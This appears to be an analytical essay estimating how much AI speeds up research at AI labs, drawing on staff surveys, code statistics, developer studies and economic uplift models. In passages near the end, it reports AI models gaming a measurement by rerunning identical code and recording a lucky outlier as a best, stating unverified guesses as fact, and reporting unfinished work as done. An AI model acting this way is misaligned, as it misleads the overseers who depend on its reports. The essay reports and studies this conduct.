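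In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on the survey of 16 staff for Opus 4.6 as the main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it.

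METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought replacement almost impossible had to give the same answer as someone who put the chance at 49%, so the risk could still have been substantial even if all 16 respondents had answered "unlikely". METR proposed adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also thought 16 responses were too few, but treated this as a minor issue.

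The wording could also have influenced people. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level that would require stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do. Anthropic staff may therefore overestimate how much AI speeds them up but underestimate how close it is to replacing a colleague.

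Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given the more alarming answers, but not the other 11. It explained that several of the five had contradicted themselves, for instance by also saying that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. According to the system card, all five had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but Anthropic had shown it only summaries.

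The risk report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, but "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the report had counted a missing answer as a "no", and prepared a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct this. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating research.

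In April, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. The company didn't hold follow-up conversations this time, though it suspected they would have lowered these numbers.

### Does a constant bias cancel out?

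Forecasters who extrapolate from these surveys can argue that constant exaggeration doesn't affect the growth rate. If people always report 1.5 times their true speedup, then reports of 1.25 and 4 imply true figures of 0.83 and 2.67, and the rise is 3.2-fold either way. The 0.83 would mean that AI was slowing Anthropic's researchers down in September 2025, but the growth since then would still be real.

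The argument that a constant bias cancels out is weaker if the forecast is based on the gain over unaided work, which is zero when AI doesn't help. The reported gain rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If people overstate their total speed by a constant 20%, the true gain rose from about 0.04 to 2.33, which is more than fiftyfold. If they instead triple the gain itself, the true gain rose from 0.08 to 1, which is also twelvefold. So a constant bias cancels out only if it applies to the same quantity as the forecast, and nobody knows which quantity people tend to exaggerate.

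The bias probably also grows as AI improves, because the gap between speed and value widens. The table shows this for the engineer in METR's example, who gets AI help with pull requests but not with documents.

| Coding speedup | True rise in value | Speedup on the tasks now chosen | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 6% |
| 5 times | 2.2 times | 3 times | 34% |
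| 10 times | 3.2 times | 5.5 times | 74% |

This engineer never misjudges how long anything takes. But if they report speed and readers mistake it for value, the overstatement grows with every improvement in the AI. From the first row to the last, the reported figure rises 3.7-fold, while value rises only 2.2-fold. Fading memory could have a similar effect, because staff who haven't written code by hand for a year have less and less idea how long it used to take them.

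METR avoided some of these problems by asking the same people the same question about three different dates. The median respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. By these estimates, the gain over unaided work doubled about every seven months between those first two dates. In Anthropic's surveys, it appears to have doubled every two months. Some of the difference may be real, since Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before it was public. But the changes in Anthropic's samples and questions could also explain much of it.

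Even METR's figure of 1.3 for early 2025 is based on respondents' memories. It is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial thought they were getting when AI was actually slowing them down. If the survey respondents were similarly mistaken, the true figure for early 2025 was below 1.3 and the gain has grown faster than they think. The surveys make it likely that AI helps researchers considerably more than it did in 2025, but they can't establish how fast that help is growing. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether the gains they report in 2027 match the ones they predicted.

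## How much of the labs' code and experiments comes from AI?

AI companies record the code their staff merge and the hours their agents run, so they can measure AI's share of the work without relying on people's memories of how fast they used to work. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and OpenAI reported that its research agents together run for about three times as many hours as its researchers work. But these figures measure activity, and among programmers elsewhere, large increases in activity have led to much smaller increases in finished software.

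### Code at Anthropic

The most detailed figures on code come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and other software generated some of the files, so people typed only part of the rest. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their figure also covers scripts and experimental code.

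Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. That figure covers the whole company, and the share at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, could be very different. The visible share is much lower in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 open-source code collections from 224 organisations and finds traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests. This is a minimum, since AI often leaves no trace. It is also a share of pull requests rather than of code, and one pull request can contain ten lines or ten thousand.

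The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster engineers work. Suppose each engineer at two companies used to write 100 lines of code a day. At the first company they still do, and AI adds another 400. At the second, AI writes 80 of the 100 lines and the engineer writes 20. AI's share is 80% at both companies, but the first produces five times as much code as before and the second produces the same amount. Engineers at the second company may have saved some time, or they may spend as long instructing the AI and checking its work as they used to spend writing those 80 lines.

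In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Anthropic's view in August 2026 was compatible with that guess. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code and made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the research was moving twice as fast.

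Anthropic also measures the volume of code. The number of lines merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The paper's introduction compares with 2021–2025 instead, which isn't quite the same, since output was already rising in 2025.)

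The two figures together show that Claude accounts for nearly all of the increase in code since 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, the other lines came to 1.6 times the 2024 level, and if it wrote 90%, they came to 0.8 times. Anthropic's engineers may therefore be typing either more or less code than in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and its staff reported only a fourfold gain for Mythos Preview. The company doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the figure. But some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but, as with the researcher's dashboards, they were probably worth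 less than that much time. Kwa has tried to estimate how much extra research eight times as much code implies. The answer depends partly on how much of the code is for work of this kind.

### Open-ended problems and the next step

Anthropic has Claude judge from session records whether Claude Code succeeded, meaning that it clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. Claude did in about two hours what would normally have been two to three days of work.

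Claude may grade Claude's work too leniently. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month. The success rate rises even without a better model if engineers learn which problems suit the agent. If they give it harder problems, the rate understates how much the model has improved.

A test with a fixed task avoids the second problem. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was and don't carry over to real training runs. The goal is also unusually clear, as in METR's fine-tuning pilot.

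Claude had more freedom in a project Anthropic published in April 2026, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers scored 23% after about a week. Claude agents, which designed all their own experiments, scored 97% after 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

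Choosing what to try next is a larger part of everyday research. To test how well models do this, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had gone on a detour. It showed several models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred the choice made by Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the choice made by Mythos Preview 64% of the time. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

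The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview chooses better than they do. On a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If all decisions were of these two kinds, a model with these success rates would win most comparisons only if researchers had chosen badly in more than two-thirds of them. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64% win rate, and it suggests that AI is becoming more useful in a part of research that counts of code don't measure.

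### Agents and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 agent-hours per person per working day, or roughly one agent running day and night for each member of the organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than total human working time.

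Running time measures how long agents are active, and an agent can produce far more or far less in an hour than a person does. The total rises when an agent spends all night on a mistaken idea, and it falls when an agent finishes in ten minutes what used to take an hour, unless someone gives it more to do. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much research.

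Agent use also varies widely between researchers. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At the start of the year, the median researcher used agents only modestly. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

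In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments even if they work as before. A brief check and a month-long study also each count as one experiment, so the number could rise if agents made small experiments easier to launch.

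In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest class of model, for security reasons, and the computing power used for Astra experiments fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, which suggests that a shortage of chips had been limiting their experiments at least as much as a shortage of code.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. The amount of text grew in every phase between January and August. Code dominated in January, and the agents have since done much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of their output, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while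 the project's code may take thousands of lines.

Researchers also ask their colleagues for less help. Posts in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels have declined, and one team stopped holding its help sessions so it could work on other improvements. This is one of the better signs in the account that agents save people time, because people have stopped doing some of their earlier work.

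OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Its success rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 76%, because OpenAI counts tasks as successful even when a person had to step in, while Anthropic's figure covers only sessions that needed no correction.

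In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, Anthropic tried to measure AI's share of its research and development more broadly. It sorted the work by level of automation. Claude leads 26% of it, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). This is far below Claude's share of the code, as one would expect, since an agent can write every line of a project that a person directs.

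Even this broader share doesn't measure the speedup. If the work Claude leads had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, staff would finish their old workload about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if much of what Claude leads is work nobody would have done before. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor measures like this one.

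### Programmers outside the AI companies

Two studies from 2026 compare AI use with programmers' output in more detail. The first, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the average developer was making 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The pull requests had also become larger, and the study estimates that developers were changing about 2.2 times as many lines. The amount of code therefore roughly doubled at this company, compared with an eightfold rise at Anthropic, where the AI share was lower, at just over 80%.

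AI probably caused only part of the doubling. Developers had started using it in different months, so He and colleagues compared each person's output before and after, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46. This estimate could be too low, because the method leaves out any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as automated code review. It could also be too high, because people chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter versions of the comparison gave smaller gains, neither clearly different from zero.

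Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company's spending on AI grew much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for Claude Code rose twentyfold per developer, to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $856 worth of AI in two days, but such spending can be a poor guide to output.

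The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, and developers didn't follow them with more fixes. That is only partly reassuring, because people were also checking less and may have missed faults. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and many of those reviews were approvals without comment. In the public AI projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, contributors with the strongest signs of automation had another person review fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck there too.

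He and colleagues had no measure of what the extra code accomplished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, came closer by tracking the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to the release of finished software. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, and finally agents that work alone.

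| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step from lines of code to releases. Agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, raised lines of code by 741% on their own, close to Anthropic's eightfold increase, but releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work of reviewing, combining and releasing code, which extra code does little to replace.

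They also looked at four large app marketplaces, where new apps have become more common since mid-2025. But people's total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

The study leaves out software that companies use only internally, which includes most of the code AI researchers write for their experiments. A script that tests one idea serves its purpose once the experiment has run, even if nobody releases it. The drop from 17.3 to 1.3 may therefore overstate the loss in research, although each experiment still needs chips and someone to decide whether to trust the result.

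## How much does faster coding speed up AI research as a whole?

Estimating the effect of faster coding on AI research as a whole requires a model of how researchers combine coding with the rest of their work. Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on any field of research depends mainly on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severely the other tasks limit progress. AI companies face such limits even when code is written faster, because researchers still have to plan and interpret experiments, and the company still has to run them on a limited supply of chips.

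### When every project needs the same mix of work

Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on everything else, and every project needs the two in the same ratio. She can't make up for less thinking by writing more code. If b is the share of her time that coding used to take, and AI makes coding g times as fast, a project that used to take one day now takes

b/g + (1 − b) days.

If a researcher used to spend half her time coding (b = 0.5) and coding becomes eight times as fast, work that took her a day now takes 0.56 days, so she finishes about 1.8 times as many projects. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would only double her output. The general limit is 1/(1 − b), which is about 1.4 for someone who used to code for 30% of the week and 3.3 for someone who coded for 70%.

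The limit is much higher if AI takes over more than coding. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR described AI systems that execute all of the research, including running experiments and analysing results, while people only set the direction. If execution used to take 90% of researchers' time, they could do ten times as much research, even if the research still needed execution and direction-setting in the same proportions.

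Fixed proportions also limit how much code the researcher can use. If she can finish at most twice as many projects, and each needs as much code as before, she can use at most twice as much code. But Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. In fixed proportions, they could use that much only if they had previously spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding. So either they can benefit from extra code without doing more of everything else, or much of the extra code isn't contributing to their projects.

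### What eight times the code implies

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out researcher uplift from the eightfold rise. He began with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to describe output that needs two inputs:

output = code^b × other work^(1 − b).

Suppose AI gives no help with the other work, so that its quantity stays the same while code grows by a factor M. Researcher uplift U is then

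U = M^b.

For M = 8 and b = 0.5, U is the square root of eight, or 2.83. Eight times the code is three doublings, and each doubling raises output by 41%. Extra code always adds something here, so the gain has no ceiling, whereas in fixed proportions it stops at two. (METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests uses the same formula, which is why a tenfold gain in coding speed raised output about 3.2 times.)

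Kwa set b to 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values people he asked found reasonable. He is very unsure of this value and says a fuller analysis should vary it, as the table does.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Most that fixed proportions allow | Researcher uplift from 8 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
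| 60% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The uplift reaches two when b, the share of a researcher's time that coding used to take, is exactly a third. Estimates of b could easily differ by more than the gap between a third and a half, so the choice of b matters a great deal. It also varies between people, since a research engineer may have spent most of the week coding and a senior scientist very little.

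The Cobb-Douglas formula builds in one particular answer to how easily code can replace other work. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general function, in which a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, can vary. At σ = 0, the two kinds of work go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1, the function is Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values the two can increasingly stand in for each other, like butter and margarine. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then

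U = [b × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1).

Here g is coding uplift, the gain per hour of coding, and M is the gain in total code. The two differ because people spend more or less time coding once it becomes faster. Kwa set M to 8 and b to 0.5 and solved for the rest.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding uplift (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
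|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, because a large speedup in work researchers seldom do is worth about as much as a modest speedup in work that fills most of their week. When code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), researchers with fast coding tools move their time to whatever is now holding them up. They code for only 17% of the week, so to have written eight times as much code, they must produce 23 times as much per hour as before. When code is a good substitute (σ = 2), they spend more of their time coding. It takes up 83% of the week, so their hourly output needs to have risen only 4.8 times.

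The close match is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of U for each unit of σ is about

b(1 − b) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M],

which is zero when ln M = 2, or M = 7.4. At M = 8, it is only 0.02, so a whole unit of σ changes the uplift by about 2%. At 30 times the code, the same equations give an uplift of 3.5 if σ is 0.5 and 8.5 if σ is 2. The method will therefore say less and less about researcher uplift as Anthropic's output of code grows.

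It also works only with the amount of code, not with coding speed. If the eightfold figure were an increase in coding speed, the uplift would range from 2.2 to 4.5 for the same two values of σ. For this reason, Kwa prefers to measure code output. Code output partly reflects how valuable people find extra code, since they choose how much to write.

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to argue against very low values of σ. He finds it hard to believe that coding has become more than 23 times as fast, or that Anthropic's staff now spend less than 17% of their time on it, so he puts σ at 0.5 or above. The company could check this by recording how its staff divide their time. But his argument assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. Suppose engineers write twice as much of the code their projects need, and also write conveniences that add six times the old volume. Their total output would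 be eight times as large, but their useful output would only have doubled, and fixed proportions could still hold.

### Corrections in both directions

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script that draws a chart, more than high-stakes code, such as a change to a large training run. Kwa models this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27-fold speedup on low-stakes code comes with a threefold speedup on high-stakes code. He also assumes that neither kind can easily replace the other. If people used to split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in total code means that low-stakes code speeds up 22.6-fold and high-stakes code 2.8-fold, and researcher uplift falls from 2.83 to 2.49. Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time, which gives an uplift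 between 2.33 and 2.66.

The new code may also be wordier. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Kwa estimates that they added 1.83 times as many lines with AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57, though he calls this estimate sketchy. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor of 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and uplift in his model with two kinds of code is between 1.84 and 2.08.

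Kwa doubts that wordier code accounts for more than a factor of about two. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and people have the impression that newer models aren't much wordier, so most of the later growth should be real. Even if the first 2.5-fold rise was all wordiness, a 3.2-fold gain would remain, and the simple formula would give an uplift of 1.8. The argument is weaker if researchers have stopped reading the code, since agents could then make it longer without anyone objecting.

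Some code comes from "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy. The formulas already allow for some of this, because each additional line is worth less than the one before. They also imply a minimum value for these tasks. If AI makes a job 25 times as fast and a researcher sensibly chooses to do it, then work that would have taken her an hour without AI must be worth at least 1/25 of an hour of her ordinary work. Otherwise, she would have spent the time on something else.

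However, staff may write code with an agent because it's fun, even when they would achieve more by thinking about their last experiment. Kwa expects this problem to grow as coding gets faster, whereas he treats wordiness as closer to a fixed factor.

Nate Rush, one of the researchers behind METR's developer trials, gives these objections more weight. In a comment that Kwa published with the analysis, he suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it nearly worthless. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, for which the simple formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush agrees that a doubling of individual researchers' output is plausible, but thinks no single measure can establish it. He also worries that Anthropic's researchers have gained less than the company's average. That average includes anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, and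 much of the gain may belong to engineers who build products.

Other adjustments raise the estimate. The calculations so far assume that AI doesn't speed up the half of the job that isn't coding. If AI makes that half even 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. That half would have to go twice as fast for the staff's own estimate of a fourfold gain to be literally true.

Claude probably helps with work other than coding, since it also analyses results and suggests next steps. But when Anthropic asked 18 staff in April how Mythos Preview compared with a colleague, the weaknesses they named included research taste, checking its own work, and managing vague tasks that last a week. When the company searched 886 everyday uses of Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, for mistakes, it found that Claude had stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 and reported unfinished or unchecked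 work as done in 16. Catching such errors takes time from the work that AI is supposed to free people to do. Choosing what to study could be even harder to speed up. For this reason, Iyer argues in *Does AI speed up research?* that research taste is the main limit on the pace of research, but the essay provides no measurement of this.

Kwa estimates that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5 and thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. That is a reasonable central estimate if coding really took half of researchers' time, but Rush's assumptions aren't extreme, and at b = 0.4 they would give an uplift of 1.4. The code data make a substantial gain probable but don't show that it has exceeded a factor of two.

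### From faster researchers to faster research

Researchers who work 2.5 times as fast still share the same chips, so the company's research speeds up by less than that. Ryan Greenblatt set out his weighting of labour and computing power as a formula in the Redwood Research essay on Mythos Preview:

research speedup = L^0.55 × C^0.45.

L is the uplift in researchers' labour, counted as a serial uplift, and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. The exponents add to one because a company whose people and chips all worked twice as fast would do the same research in half the time. The formula describes the pace at one moment and doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

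If computing power is held fixed (C = 1) to isolate the effect of AI help, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, which is the figure Kwa gives. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Researcher uplift | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
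|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.83 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| **Uplift needed to double the pace** | **10** | **3.5** | **2.7** |

Uncertainty about the labour exponent therefore matters as much as uncertainty about the uplift itself. Across Greenblatt's range of exponents, the uplift needed for a doubling runs from 2.83 to 10.

The formula also shows how a company's research could speed up dramatically even while the speedup from AI is still modest. In Kwa's hypothetical example, computing power grows eightfold and researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Research would go about 5.1 times as fast, but AI would account for only a factor of two, and the additional chips for a factor of 2.5.

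Faster research speeds up the improvement of AI models by a smaller factor, because models also improve through larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. By his figures, a fourfold uplift makes research 2.15 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3.

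### Could chips be the tighter limit?

Greenblatt's formula sets no limit on what faster researchers can achieve with the same chips, but many people think there is one. They argue that a shortage of chips would hold back research, much as the other work does when only coding gets faster. Small experiments need few chips, but Anthropic notes that promising ideas also have to be tested at scale. Tests close to full scale need more chips as the company's best models grow, so a larger supply of chips may not allow many more of these tests. OpenAI's experience in August also suggests that chips limit research, since researchers quickly filled most of the capacity freed when it restricted work on Astra.

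The elasticity of substitution, σ, can also describe this case. Suppose labour still starts with a weight of 0.55, but σ between labour and computing power is 0.5 instead of 1. An uplift of L then speeds up research by a factor of 1/(0.55/L + 0.45). An uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.55 times as fast, compared with 1.77 times when σ is 1. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 11 instead of 3.5, and no uplift can make research more than about 2.2 times as fast. The two formulas nearly agree for small gains, so evidence from a period when AI helped only a little can't show which one is right.

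In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland describe a hypothetical AI company with today's chips but far fewer researchers, who also have much less time to work. Most people would expect this company to improve its algorithms much more slowly. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects this should also expect a company with many more and much faster researchers to improve its algorithms correspondingly faster, even without extra chips.

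The argument is good evidence that labour matters, but it doesn't show how much adding labour would help. If researchers worked at a quarter of their present speed, Greenblatt's formula would put research at 47% of its present pace, and the version with the ceiling would put it at 38%. The predictions differ more if researchers work four times as fast, when the pace rises by a factor of 2.1 under Greenblatt's formula and 1.7 under the version with the ceiling. Slower researchers could therefore be a disaster for the company even if faster ones wouldn't help as much.

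Even if computing power limits research, extra labour can make better use of it. Careful researchers design smaller experiments, stop hopeless runs early and find bugs before they waste a week of computing. They can also make programs run faster, and AI is very good at this. In one Anthropic test, Mythos Preview made a kernel (a small program that runs on an AI chip) about 400 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a person would need 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. Research code is rarely as inefficient as a test program, but even a twofold improvement would let the same chips run twice as many experiments.

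Agents can also waste computing time. In another case from the same document, Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded one such outlier in its notes as a new best.

The dispute extends to the far future. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI holds that progress from faster research alone would stall if labour and computing power complement each other, while Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks chips might not slow progress until a late stage. The disagreement is smaller for gains of the size AI companies may be seeing now. An uplift of 2.5 gives a research speedup of 1.7 by Greenblatt's formula and about 1.5 with the ceiling.

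### Why a fourfold gain can mean less than a doubling

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, but in the same April 2026 document Anthropic put the effect on its overall progress "below 2×". In its June document for Mythos 5, Anthropic used a stricter phrase, saying the acceleration was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling", and added that it was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. Kwa attributes the June phrase to the April document. The table applies Greenblatt's figures to several estimates of researcher uplift. The last column includes the one-third of progress that he attributes to larger training runs.

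| Estimate of researcher uplift | Uplift | Research speedup | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Kwa's simple formula | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Staff survey, taken literally | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The survey is easy to reconcile with "below 2×", because the only figure above two comes from taking the survey literally and counting research alone. Kwa's estimate is harder to reconcile with "well short", because research that runs 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast is fairly close to a doubling. The two fit better if Anthropic counts progress from larger training runs, or if chips limit its research more than Greenblatt assumes.

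Another of Anthropic's April estimates gives the second explanation some support. The company said that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 times unaided productivity. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this, since Greenblatt puts the requirement at about five times and understands the AI Futures Project's model to put it at about eight. Anthropic didn't publish its formula, but we can calculate what its estimate would imply for the observed fourfold uplift under different assumptions. If the exponent is constant, it must be about 0.19 for 40 times the labour to double the pace, and a fourfold uplift then speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. With a ceiling of the kind described above (σ = 0.5 and a labour weight of 0.51), the same uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 1.6. Anthropic's statements are consistent with either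 figure.

The survey answers also may not have measured researcher uplift in this sense. Anthropic later said the question was about output, which low-value tasks can inflate. In that case, a fortyfold answer on the same survey might correspond to a much smaller real uplift, and Anthropic's requirement would be less strange than it looks.

As of August, Anthropic still judged that the pace had not doubled, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Under Kwa's and Greenblatt's middle assumptions, research would move twice as fast as it would without AI once Anthropic's engineers merged about 12 times as much code as they used to, if the new code was as useful as the old.

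## Should partial speedup shorten doubling times before full automation?

AI already helps people do the research that improves AI capabilities, so capabilities should be doubling faster than they would without AI, long before AI can do all of the work. But a modest speedup shortens doubling times only slightly, and several other changes can hide or cancel the effect.

Few people dispute that progress depends on research effort, and Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate why by imagining a company with few researchers. But AI help for researchers doesn't enlarge training runs, so the argument applies only to the two-thirds of progress that Greenblatt attributes to algorithms.

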